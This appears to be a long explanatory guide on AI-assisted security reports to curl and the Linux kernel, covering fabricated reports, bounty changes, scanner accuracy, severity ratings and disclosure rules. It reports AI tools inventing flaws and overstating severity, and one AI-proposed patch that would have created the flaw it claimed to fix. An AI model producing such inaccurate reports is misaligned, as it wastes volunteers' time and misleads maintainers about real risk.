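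In January 2026 a person Stenberg had ridiculed told him that he had ruined their professional life. Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, since he knew the person only by an alias, but the conversation reminded him that such reporters are often "just ordinary mislead humans" who might learn from a mistake. He still defended ridicule, arguing that nobody should report a flaw they do not understand and cannot reproduce.

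Some people suggested charging a fee for each report and refunding it for valid ones. Stenberg thought this would reduce the number of reports, but he found it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. The remaining option was to remove the reward. Curl paid 500 dollars for a low-severity flaw and up to 10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg thought this was why every reporter claimed to have found a critical flaw. The project blamed the bounty for tempting dishonest people to invent flaws, in a new policy quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The bounty's last day was 31 January 2026. Other bounty programmes later paused for similar reasons.

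It is unclear how much ending the rewards reduced fabricated reports. On 4 February Stenberg thought it might make little difference. Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) reported that the inflow had "dried out substantially", but curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and some reporters may not have found the new address. When curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, the fabricated reports did not return in large numbers, but AI tools had also improved by then. Money was not the only cause of such reports. According to Brockmeier, an audience member at Stenberg's February talk described a 600 per cent rise in them at a project that had never offered a bounty.

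### Should maintainers treat fabricated reports as malicious?

Seth Larson, who triages security reports for several open-source projects, had proposed a harsher approach in December 2024. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* sets out his reasoning. Fabricated reports look plausible at first, so refuting them takes time. They are also spread over thousands of projects, and maintainers rarely compare notes or ask for help because security reports are confidential. Larson concluded that maintainers should treat low-quality reports as if they were malicious and put as little effort into the reply as the reporter put into the report. They should say in a line or two that the report looks AI-generated or wrong, ask for more justification, and close it. He also asked reporters to stop using language models to detect vulnerabilities, to have a human review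 every report, and to provide a fix.

Larson (2024), in *Slop security reports for open source*, argues that a worthless report takes the same amount of a volunteer's time whether its sender is a swindler or a well-meaning beginner. He lists language models, faulty scans and a lack of critical thinking as possible causes of such reports.

Some senders may be swindlers. Sintonen believed that evilginx was exploiting companies that would rather pay a small bounty than hire an expert to check the claim. But Stenberg thought that many of curl's reporters sincerely wanted to help. They had asked a chatbot to find a security problem, assumed that it could, and passed on its answer.

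Larson's advice about the first reply is still mostly sound. A volunteer can't judge a stranger's motives from a report, and a short reply that invites more evidence does an honest person little harm. The reporter's sincerity matters more after that, because a beginner can learn from an explanation but not from a ban. The weak part of the advice is the request for "more justification", which a chatbot can supply endlessly. A request for a reproducer that runs against the current release is harder to satisfy with invented text.

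If the user is sincere, the assistant is also best placed to prevent a report of an invented flaw. A user who asks it to "find the vulnerability in this code" assumes that there is one, and if the assistant finds nothing it can confirm, it has to say so.

Larson's request that people stop looking for vulnerabilities with language models fitted the evidence when he made it. As late as May 2025, Stenberg had not seen one valid security report made with AI help. That changed on 11 August, when Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to search for flaws, reported a real vulnerability in curl, later assigned CVE-2025-9086. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) describes what followed. In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in curl's support for an old login method. It did not receive a CVE, but only because another bug made the code unreachable. He then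 sent more than two hundred other suspected flaws, most of them found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. On 23 September, Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle reported another vulnerability, found with the company's own AI tools.

Rogers and Fort's lists grew to 809 suspected problems, and curl's developers confirmed and fixed about 15 per cent, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Most of the fixes were for small bugs. That rate is no higher than the share of bounty reports that identified vulnerabilities in the bounty's better years, yet Stenberg was delighted with the lists. Few of the entries were obviously false, and even those he dismissed often contained some insight. Rogers and Fort presented the entries as possible issues, and curl's developers had agreed to go through them.

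One entry reads very differently from the reports of invented flaws. It names a file, `lib/vauth/krb5_gssapi.c`, and quotes a line that exits a function early if a message has an unexpected length. The code that frees the memory comes a few lines later, so each early exit leaves some memory occupied, and a malicious server could trigger this repeatedly until the program ran out. The mistake had been in curl for over a decade. A maintainer can open the file and check the report in a minute.

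Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities curl was waiting to announce. Two of the six reports that arrived that week were plainly fabricated. A maintainer who rejected every report that looked AI-written would have rejected valid ones too, and a ban on hunting with AI would have left real flaws in curl. Rogers supported ending the bounty, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, so he evidently saw no conflict between using AI to find bugs and discouraging people from submitting whatever it produced.

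Larson's demand for human review holds up better, and so does Stenberg's rule that reporters must understand and reproduce what they report. Stenberg's rule is hard for users who can't program to follow. An assistant can run the reproducer for them and explain the result, but they may still be unable to answer a maintainer's question about the cause. In that case, they should send the short reproducer and say that an assistant helped find the problem and that they can't explain the cause.

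## curl since March 2026: real bugs reported as vulnerabilities

The reports curl received changed after it returned to HackerOne in March 2026. By April, Stenberg was seeing more of them than ever. Nearly all showed signs of AI help, and most were right about the code. One sign was that several people would send the same finding, with more matching detail than he thought human writers could produce. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. But the reports were often wrong about whether an attacker could use the bug. An assistant that can read and run code will probably now make this mistake more often than it invents a flaw.

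### More reports, and more true ones

By April 2026, curl was receiving reports at about double the average rate for 2025. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), written about halfway between the April and June releases, puts the rate at more than one a day, four to five times that of 2024. By then the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the June release, already a project record. It refused all vulnerability reports for all of July so that the maintainers could rest. About ten new reports arrived every day over the weekend of 17 October and the days that followed, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

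A report of a real bug takes more work to handle than an invented one. Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code and draft an advisory. In the spring this work took up almost all his days, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

In April the team was confirming 15 to 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI-written reports became common. In 2026 up to November, about 43 per cent of reports described ordinary bugs. The remaining reports, roughly two in five, gave curl nothing new to fix, even though fabricated reports had practically disappeared. One common cause is that people report behaviour that curl's documentation already explains or warns about, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*.

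### Forty-five findings in one email

The clearest measurement comes from a November report by Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities and sends the maintainers its findings with proposed fixes. According to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026), the scanner uses several of Anthropic's Claude models, including Mythos. Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, signed curl up in late October. Early on 5 November, curl received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. The email also listed 23 findings as ordinary bugs, so the scanner had already classified its findings as one or the other.

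Each finding came with a written report and a reproducer, and many came with a patch. Stenberg posted the 45 claimed vulnerabilities on curl's public issue tracker one by one, over several days, to spare his colleagues. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) he gives their verdicts:

- **Five were vulnerabilities.** All five rated low, including the one the scanner had called medium.
- **Thirty-six were plain bugs.** The code was wrong, but the team saw no security problem worth the name.
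- **Three were not bugs at all.**
- **One had the matter backwards.** It treated curl's correct code as the flaw, and the patch it proposed would have created the vulnerability it warned of.

The last of these is a good reason never to apply a security patch based only on its explanation. An assistant should run the attack on both the current code and the patched code. If the attack fails on the current code but works on the patched code, the patch creates the flaw it was supposed to fix.

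The table compares these verdicts with curl's earlier reports, in per cent.

| Reports | Vulnerabilities | Plain bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 15 | 19 | 66 |
| 2026, before the scanner's email | 15–16 (in April) | about 43 | about 41 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11 | 80 | 9 |

In the early years about a third of reports pointed to something wrong in the code, compared with nine in ten in the scanner's batch, but the share that were vulnerabilities hardly changed. Stenberg concluded that the findings were of high quality but that the scanner labeled far too many of them vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl's team had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier. The scanner exaggerated only at the bottom of the severity scale and rated nothing high or critical.

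Earlier AI tools had found a similar mix of bugs and vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) credits them with 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

All of the reports had reproducers, so having one could not distinguish the five from the 36. Stenberg says that writing a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two". An assistant that has seen a test program crash has therefore done the easy part, and it still has to answer CERT/CC's question about what the attacker gains.

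Even a batch this accurate was a burden. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. No user had complained about the problems the scanner found, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

### Where curl draws the line

An older report, unrelated to the scanner, shows how the team decides that a real bug is not a vulnerability. It concerned certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. A wildcard certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `www.example.com`. Curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, with nothing before the dot, which the standard forbids. The team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests to keep it from returning.

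The curl project then declined to issue a CVE, for reasons set out in *a CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026). The internet's naming system cannot look up a name that begins with a dot, so somebody would have to add the name to a file on the victim's computer. The victim would then have to connect to that name, and the impostor's site would need a wildcard certificate for the same domain. A person who can edit that file can usually do worse things to the machine, and a person who holds that certificate can already pose as `www.example.com` without the bug. The bug therefore gives an attacker almost nothing, a level of severity that curl's maintainers call "lower than LOW".

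The reporter appealed to MITRE, which contacted the curl project on 10 February 2026. On 24 June, after the project had explained its reasoning three times, MITRE agreed that the bug was not a vulnerability.

The curl project did issue a CVE for another bug involving a dot, this time at the end of a domain name. A site may store cookies for its own domain but not for a whole suffix such as `co.uk`, which thousands of unrelated sites share. Curl's check failed when the suffix ended in a dot, so a site reached as `example.co.uk.` could set a cookie that curl would later send to other sites under `co.uk.`, as Stenberg explains in another post. This bug looks as trivial in the code as the earlier one, but here the attacker needs no access to the victim's computer, only a website that the victim visits under the dotted name.

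For rating the flaws that do count, curl defines its four levels in words and refuses to use CVSS:

- **Low** is for flaws that are truly hard or unlikely to exploit, for example because they depend on exact timing or a rare option.
- **Medium** flaws are easier to reach, but something else usually has to go wrong before they become serious.
- **High** flaws are serious in themselves and not hard to exploit.
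- **Critical** means that a stranger can easily take over a common system remotely, without the user doing anything.

The same document lists problems that the curl project does not count as vulnerabilities. If a malicious server can only make curl crash, the project will probably treat this as a plain bug, even though many people would call it a denial of service. A malicious server can already stall a transfer or send endless data, and applications have to cope with that anyway. The list also includes small memory leaks, misuse that the documentation warns against, and commands that an attacker tricks the user into typing. An assistant can check a finding against this list in less time than it takes to write a report.

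### "Crazy combos" and a 9.8

Many of the new reports depend on what Stenberg calls "crazy combos", strange sequences of options that AI models try until something misbehaves. Curl's library, libcurl, has more than 300 options, which a program can combine in almost endless ways. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) argues that such findings rarely endanger anybody, because either no real application uses the sequence or it fails every time, so a programmer who wrote it would notice at once.

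One flaw that curl published in June occurred only if an application set an extremely rare option for ordering HTTP/2 transfers, reset the transfer and then closed it. libcurl then accessed memory it had already freed, a mistake called a use-after-free. The application's programmer has to write all three steps. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) cites the option's rarity as a reason for caution in judging the danger, and curl rated the flaw low. Yet INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows a CVSS score of 9.8, "critical". That score normally belongs to a flaw that lets any stranger on the network take full control with little effort.

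A user who looks up the number and finds the word "critical" has good reason to be frightened. The assistant should open the maintainers' advisory and explain why its rating differs from the one the user found. It should then ask whether the user's program sets the affected option, since most people's programs won't.

Stenberg argues against publishing such flaws because each CVE creates work for other people. He estimates that libcurl has about thirty billion installations, and each new CVE sends security teams around the world to check and update theirs. His argument is weakest where it assumes that nobody uses the sequence. He says the curl project does not know how people use its software, and most programs that contain libcurl are not open to inspection. An assistant can partly check the assumption by searching public code for programs that combine the options in question. Finding one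 widely used program that does so would be a strong argument for a higher rating, while finding none would be weaker evidence for a lower one.

### The flaw that deserved alarm

OSS Scanner, which labelled 36 plain bugs as vulnerabilities, also found one of the worst flaws in curl for years. Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find a use-after-free (UAF) that a malicious server could exploit while curl was uploading data to it, and reported the flaw on 15 September 2026. The report included a complete packaged environment in which curl's team could watch the attack succeed. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) calls the report and the reproducer "awesome". RCE stands for remote code execution, which means that the attacker can run their own instructions on the victim's machine. The fabricated HTTP/3 report of 2025 had also raised the prospect of remote code execution, but nobody could reproduce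 its debugger output.

The team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high severity, only the third flaw to get that rating since 2021. They didn't rate it critical because the attack depended on several unlikely conditions. For instance, the victim had to upload a file of roughly the right size to a hostile server, and the attacker had to know how memory was arranged on that system. Stenberg thought a real attempt would most likely just crash curl.

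Even so, the team took four weeks to publish the fix. It shortened its usual eight-week release cycle to six weeks, but no further because it did not want to introduce new mistakes by rushing. On 7 October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that a release on 14 October would fix a serious flaw, without giving details. The team told operating system distributors and curl's paying support customers more in advance. On 14 October, it published the fix and an explanation of the flaw, along with 23 other security fixes.

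Stenberg had expected half his audience to find the warning overblown and the other half too mild. Two days later, he reported mostly silence in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), which he took as a good sign. Press coverage was also measured. The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) mentions the strict conditions in its summary.

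An assistant can use these dates to calm a user who has found something this serious. When someone demonstrated a takeover of a program on billions of devices, the right response was a private report the same day, followed by a month of quiet work.

The rating is also a reason not to apply curl's definitions mechanically. Under those definitions, a high-severity flaw is "not hard" to exploit, and a flaw that is truly hard to exploit is low severity. Stenberg considered this flaw extremely difficult to exploit in practice, so applying the definitions literally might have produced a low rating. The team evidently gave more weight to what the attacker would gain.

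### Minor flaws go in public

That distinction has mattered much more since 26 October 2026, when curl changed where people should send their reports. Flaws that the finder considers low or medium severity now go to the public issue tracker on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private, on HackerOne. A finder who is unsure can start on HackerOne, and the team will say how it rates the flaw. Curl does not accept vulnerability reports by email.

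Stenberg said his main reason was survival. After the week of ten reports a day, the maintainers were close to the limit of what they could handle. He did not expect the change to reduce the work per report, but he hoped more people would share it by checking claims, improving fixes and helping to write advisories. Making fixes public from the start also lets researchers examine them before the release. Whenever curl announced a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers immediately used AI tools on the fixes to look for gaps and similar mistakes.

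Stenberg concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, which harms curl's users, and says he sees no way around it. Some people also worried that a finder would post a high-severity flaw in public by mistake. Stenberg thinks this unlikely, because researchers almost never understate the severity of what they find, and over 90 per cent of past submissions quickly turned out to be below high severity.

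Stenberg's argument is sound for the reports he has seen, but it depends on people continuing to exaggerate severity. If assistants learn to be modest about severity, as they should, some will eventually understate it. The scanner's email may have included an understated vulnerability among the 23 findings labelled as ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined when Stenberg published the results.

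The public process lets outsiders correct the maintainers, who have a motive to rate flaws low because every confirmed one means more work. A maintainer first marks a new issue as awaiting assessment, and anybody can comment. The team then labels it low, medium or "none", and Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, promises to look again if someone makes a convincing case. The CVE database receives the details only on the day of the release that contains the fix, so most people still learn about the flaw and the fix at the same time.

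An assistant that always advises private reporting will now give curl's users the wrong instructions most of the time. If it sends a minor flaw to HackerOne, a maintainer has to read it, close it and ask the user to submit it again on GitHub. This wastes a volunteer's time, but posting a serious flaw publicly is worse because nobody can take it back. The assistant should therefore recommend the public tracker only when the project's written policy allows it and the flaw is clearly minor. If there is any sign that an attacker could run code or read secrets, the user should report privately, however unlikely the attack looks. The Linux kernel has its own rule on what to report in public, but for a project that has published no such rule, private reporting remains the safe default.

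The assistant also has to check the current reporting policy each time. In 2026, curl changed its reporting channel three times and accepted no reports for a month, so advice recalled from training would have been out of date for much of the year.

Wherever people send a report, curl asks them to explain the problem in their own words. Stenberg wants a human to write the first paragraph and explain in a few sentences what is wrong and what harm it does. He regards this as a test, because someone who cannot write that paragraph has not yet understood the flaw. An assistant can help by asking the user to try writing it, then correcting only the factual errors.

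### Why curl does not ignore AI-found reports

People who object to AI on ethical grounds often tell Stenberg to ignore the reports it produces. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he replies that a flaw is just as dangerous to curl's users if a machine found it, and that pretending otherwise would betray them. He accepts that no law obliges an open-source project to fix anything, but curl's reputation depends on fixing flaws, and some of its maintainers sell support contracts that promise secure releases. He no longer calls these reports slop, because the word suggests that they are wrong.

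The proposal has also become impractical. Curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the preceding months, and all involved AI to some extent, so ignoring AI would mean ignoring everyone. That includes Aisle, which had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl by October, more than any other group or person. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, has only praise for working with Aisle.

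The July closure is the best evidence for the other side. For a month curl ignored every report, whether a person or an AI had found the flaw, and no emergency followed. Stenberg admitted afterwards that he could not yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of the pause, though he would be surprised if they had. But a pause like this only delays repairs, and anyone with similar tools can find the same bugs in the meantime. A user who found a minor flaw in curl that July would have seen a notice asking them to come back in August. The right advice was to keep the reproducer, wait, and test it again on the newest version before sending it. Stenberg ignored one person who emailed his private address instead.

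## The Linux kernel: reporting rules written for AI assistants

The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, controls the hardware and keeps each user's programs and data apart, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Curl decides where a report should go by the severity of the flaw, but the kernel's developers also consider how the flaw was found. If an AI tool helped to identify it, they treat it as public knowledge. They have also written instructions addressed to AI assistants.

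### Why the developers changed the rules

Two years ago, the kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week, according to a comment by security team member Willy Tarreau that Willison (2026) reposted in April. The rate then rose to about ten a week, an increase Tarreau attributed entirely to AI slop. In 2026 it reached five to ten a day. Most of these reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Every day, the team also received reports of the same bug from two people who had used similar tools, which had not happened before.

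Tarreau had already tightened the rules several times. In August 2025, he told bug reporters how the developers expected them to collaborate, partly because some reports were "only AI-generated without verification" (Tarreau, 2025, *clarify the expected collaboration with security bugs reporters*). On 3 May 2026, he proposed the first section on AI tools (Tarreau, 2026, *clarify requirements for AI-assisted reports*). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into the kernel, replied in a parallel discussion that the project should go further and make every AI-found bug public. Tarreau added that rule within days.

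On 17 May Torvalds called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* (Tom's Hardware). The list was private, so reporters couldn't see what others had already sent, and maintainers spent their time pointing them to fixes that were weeks old.

Kernel developers also fixed more flaws with CVE numbers, about 500 in each version from 6.9 to 6.19 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). The increase doesn't by itself show that Linux is becoming less secure, as a user might conclude, because the figures count flaws the developers fixed, not flaws they introduced.

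By autumn, six months of small edits had left the guide inconsistent. Goodtech's *Linux 7.4* reports that on 29 November Torvalds merged 14 patches in which Tarreau reorganised it. According to Rudra (2026) in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, the largest patch only reorders paragraphs, and the others each change one paragraph. Much of the September wording should therefore still apply. The table shows the main differences.

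| | September 2026 | After the November rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| AI-found bug | One passage sends the report to a public list, another to maintainers only | Fix and short description in public, full report to maintainers only |
| Reproducer for such a bug | Mention that it exists, send it if asked | Send it privately with the report |
| First-time reporters | No stated limit | One report, then wait until someone confirms it is in good shape |
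| Answering questions | "Promptly" | Within 7 days, or the developers will probably drop the report |
| Attachments | Avoid where possible | Plain-text source files allowed; no archives, binaries or PDFs |

Tarreau also removed the security list's address from two other pages of the kernel's documentation. He suspected that many people had found it there and never read the guide. An assistant that supplies the address from memory also lets users skip the guide.

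### What a report must contain

The September text of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* lists four things that every security report needs:

- **An exact version.** The reporter gives a version number or a commit ID, which identifies one precise state of the code. "Latest mainline" is useless because the newest code keeps changing. The developers also reject version numbers from distributors such as Ubuntu, so a user who found the bug on Ubuntu has to check it against the code from kernel.org. Many reports describe bugs that somebody has already fixed.
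- **A description.** It includes log output showing the problem and explains why the kernel is at fault.
- **A reproducer.** The developers accept source code or a script, but not a program they can't read.
- **The conditions.** These include settings, permissions and timing.

The developers also advise that AI-assisted reports be short, with the important facts first, and in plain text, because the symbols that chatbots use for headings and bold type clutter an email. Reports should state only consequences that someone can verify, since a list of possible disasters does not help the developers. Their example of an acceptable claim is "this bug permits any user to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN", a permission to reconfigure the network.

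The reporter should also test both the reproducer and any proposed fix. According to Samuel's summary in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, said in an August talk that even the best models produce false positives a quarter to a third of the time. He and his colleagues ask for a fix partly to filter these out. This works only if someone runs the fix, since a model can write a neat fix for a flaw that doesn't exist.

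Before doing any of this, the assistant should read the guide and the kernel's threat model, which the developers keep in a separate file. Most reports to the security list describe ordinary bugs, and the developers blame this on reporters who do not know the threat model. Reading the threat model literally can also mislead reporters. Safin (2026), in *explain what is and is not a security bug*, pointed out that it entitles local users to a "fair share" of the machine's resources, so someone could privately report slightly unfair scheduling as a vulnerability. The guide prevents this with a second test, which reserves the security list for urgent bugs that an attacker can easily exploit and that threaten many users.

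One passage lists the assistant's steps in order. The assistant should get the current code and note the commit ID, verify that the bug is real, write a fix that compiles without warnings, identify the change that introduced the bug, and run a script that finds the right maintainers. It then "MUST" prepare a plain-text report with the four required items. The report must begin with a temporary section that lists the recipients and reminds the user to check their email settings.

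The user has to delete that section by hand, so if it is still there when the report arrives, the maintainers can guess that nobody read the report. The user also has to be available to answer questions and run more tests. An AI agent may not sign off a patch, a step by which a person takes legal responsibility for it.

Reporting rules may work better when written for AI assistants than for the people who use them. In May, Tarreau wrote in *explain what is and is not a security bug* that AI tools were "pretty good at swallowing our doc updates", so reporters now mostly followed new instructions (Tarreau, 2026).

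### One report, before and after

Suppose a user's assistant examines the driver for a desk lamp called DemoLamp. The lamp, its driver and the bug are all invented. The driver lets the computer's administrator, root, set how many times a second the lamp blinks. It divides 1,000 by that number without checking for zero. The assistant drafts this:

```text
# CRITICAL: Kernel Memory Corruption in DemoLamp Driver

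**Severity:** Critical (CVSS 9.8)
**Affected:** latest mainline, all Ubuntu kernels

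## Executive Summary
A devastating flaw allows attackers to **crash any Linux
system at will**.

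## Potential Impact
- Denial of service across global cloud infrastructure
- Possible privilege escalation and remote code execution

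## Proof of Concept
Writing a malformed value to the driver triggers the flaw.

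## Recommended Actions
Immediate embargo, CVE assignment and emergency patch.
```

A maintainer can't act on any of it. The draft gives no usable version and no command to run, and its title is wrong, since dividing by zero stops a calculation but does not overwrite memory. The demand for a CVE is also misplaced because the security team neither assigns CVEs nor requires them. After running the command and testing a fix, the assistant could write this instead:

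```text
[DELETE THIS SECTION BEFORE SENDING
To: lamp-maintainer@example.org
Cc: led-list@example.org
Check that your email program sends plain text.]

Subject: leds: demolamp: writing 0 to blink_hz divides by zero

Version: 7.4-rc4, commit 5d1e0c7a92bf, from kernel.org

Problem: blink_hz_store() computes 1000 / hz without checking
for zero. The kernel kills the shell that wrote the value.
The rest of the system keeps running. From the log:
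    Oops: divide error: 0000 [#1] SMP
    RIP: 0010:blink_hz_store+0x2c/0x60

Reproducer, as root:
    echo 0 > /sys/class/leds/demolamp/blink_hz

Conditions: x86-64, demolamp driver loaded. Only root can
write to this file, so I see no security impact.

Fix: reject 0 as invalid. With the attached patch, the same
command prints "Invalid argument" and the log stays clean.
```

The assistant used one command to check who can write to the file and found that only root can. Root can already switch the machine off, so the bug gives an attacker nothing new. The report, including the reproducer, therefore belongs on the ordinary public list.

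If the driver let every user on the system write to that file, any of them could trigger the fault, and some systems halt completely when the kernel hits such an error. In that case, the user reporting the flaw should post only the patch in public, under a plain title such as "reject a blink rate of zero", and send the report and the command privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the patch. They should also copy in the security team, because this driver has only one maintainer.

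### Why the fix is public and the reproducer private

The developers' main argument for publishing is that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". If several researchers can find a bug at once, an attacker may already have found it too, and secrecy only delays the repair. Publishing also improves the fix, because automated tests and reviewers examine patches on the public lists. A fix sent privately misses those checks and later ends up on the lists anyway.

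On 8 May, Tarreau said he had seen about one duplicate report a day during the previous week, and some bugs had two duplicates. He had also asked a model running on his own computer to look for one class of bug in the kernel's networking code, and without any hint it found one that had recently become public. Kroah-Hartman suspected that AI companies feed one user's findings back into models that other users then query. Tarreau's experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that similar models reading the same code find the same mistakes.

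His figures do not quite support the word "systematically". If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day, one daily duplicate means that 10 to 20 per cent of reports repeated an earlier one, so most bugs had reached the list only once. But duplicates show only the bugs that people report to the kernel's developers. Attackers don't report what they find, and neither do people who lose interest, so the true overlap must be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

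Tarreau thought Torvalds's claim that such bugs are not secret was "only 99.9% true". He wanted an exception for people who had guided their tool with a lot of skill and work, but saw that most reporters would claim it because they "really think they did something exceptional". The rule he added has no such exception. When a user insists that nobody else could have found the bug, the assistant can answer that maintainers hear this often and are usually right to doubt it. The rule covers only bugs that AI helped to *identify*, so if a user found the flaw alone and asks an assistant to check it, the normal private reporting route still applies.

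The developers disagreed briefly about reproducers. Peter Zijlstra proposed allowing anyone to publish code that crashes the kernel, but not a full exploit that takes it over. Tarreau's reply shows that Torvalds liked how clear this was. The current rule is stricter and bars all reproducers from the public lists if the bug could affect security. Tarreau's reason was that published attack code mostly helps "script kiddies", who can run an attack but couldn't write one, and who he thought did the most damage.

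Withholding the reproducer mainly delays people who lack the money or skill to build an exploit themselves, and will not stop a professional. OpenAI used its models to find 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them that give an ordinary user root access, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Each exploit cost $1,279 on average, including the search. Someone who starts from a public patch already knows where to look and should spend less.

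### The case for embargoes

In late April Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, that he was tempted to give up embargoes for anything found with a language model. He thought the volume was too high and premature leaks too likely. The sharpest reply, sent in May from a company's sales address, was ROI AI's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), which called the idea "absurd". ROI AI argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under time pressure and help attackers. It said it had used language models to collect flaws that engineers had carelessly explained in public. It doubted that duplicates were common, because it had sent about a dozen reports to one project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate.

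Jacob Bachmeyer answered that secrecy has its own drawbacks and can delay a fix, so it is justified only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw. If the next person to run the same tool is an attacker, the embargo protects the attacker's exploit. Bachmeyer also noted that many projects discard AI-written reports without replying, so silence about a dozen reports proves little. He is right about the dozen reports, but ROI AI's point about attackers reading public reports is still valid, even though ROI AI had a commercial interest.

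Peisach (2026), in *explain what is and is not a security bug*, raised a related objection with the kernel's developers. He argued that even if anyone could find a bug, few people have, and announcing it brings it to many more people's attention. He cited Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw that got its own website before it had a patch or a CVE. Tarreau replied that criminals had probably been using such bugs for weeks. Tarreau gave no evidence for this, and it can't be true of every bug.

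In October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, apparently sent several unpatched kernel flaws to the public list by mistake, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). Two of them scored 9.0 and might have let attackers run code remotely. A frightened beginner with an assistant that drafts the email in seconds could make the same mistake as these professionals.

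The November rewrite partly answers these objections. ROI AI had conceded that working on a change in public was reasonable if the sensitive details stayed out, and the kernel now does something close to that. Attackers can still study a public fix before most users have installed it. But distributors lose at most a week or two of preparation, because even for a secret bug, the kernel's developers normally hold back a finished fix for no more than 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. A project with embargoes of several months would lose much more preparation time, so an assistant should not apply the kernel's rule to it.

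The guide also encourages people who are unsure whether a bug is a security issue to report it privately, because the team would rather sort through doubtful reports than miss a real one (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Since November, the full report on an AI-found bug also goes to the maintainers privately, so this advice conflicts with the rule on AI-found bugs only over the patch. A user without a tested fix has nothing to post yet and can write to the maintainers. If the user has a fix for something that looks severe and is unsure what to do with it, the assistant should suggest asking the maintainers before posting, because they can still publish the fix a day later, but nobody can withdraw it once it is public.

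### Bugs that nobody can reproduce

The September guide states that "By definition if an issue cannot be reproduced, it is not exploitable", and concludes that such an issue is not a security bug. This is true if "cannot" means that nobody could ever trigger the bug, since an exploit has to trigger it too. The rule is also a good defence against invented flaws. OpenAI used the same principle to discard false candidates by having its agents write prototype exploits and run them on isolated virtual machines.

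"Cannot be reproduced" usually means that someone tried and failed, which can be very weak evidence that an attacker would fail too. Some bugs appear only when two processor cores access the same data in the wrong order, within a tiny fraction of a second. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering such a bug. A tester who tries 1,000 times has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts a second for ten minutes gets six million tries and has about a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding (1 − e<sup>−6</sup>).

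An assistant can add a short delay to a private copy of the kernel at the point where the order matters. This works better than repeating the test because it makes the collision much more likely. The modified test shows that the wrong order does damage, but not that an attacker could produce it on an unmodified system, so the report has to mention the delay. The guide allows for this, because it lists "timing" and "code modifications" among the conditions that reporters should state.

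The developers argue that if nobody can test a fix because the bug needs rare hardware, it is probably not a security bug, since few people are exposed. That is reasonable for a 1990s device that hardly anyone still uses. But a network card for data centres may be rare among hobbyists and common in the machines that attackers most want to enter. Attackers don't need their own card to exploit the bug on those machines, even though the finder needs one to test it.

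In that case the finder should ask someone who has the equipment. The CVE records for four flaws in Intel's graphics driver credit AI-assisted static analysis, which examines code without running it. Intel's security specialists then confirmed the results. A finder without such contacts can send the maintainers the exact lines and the sequence of events that would cause the fault, and say that nobody has tested the finding.

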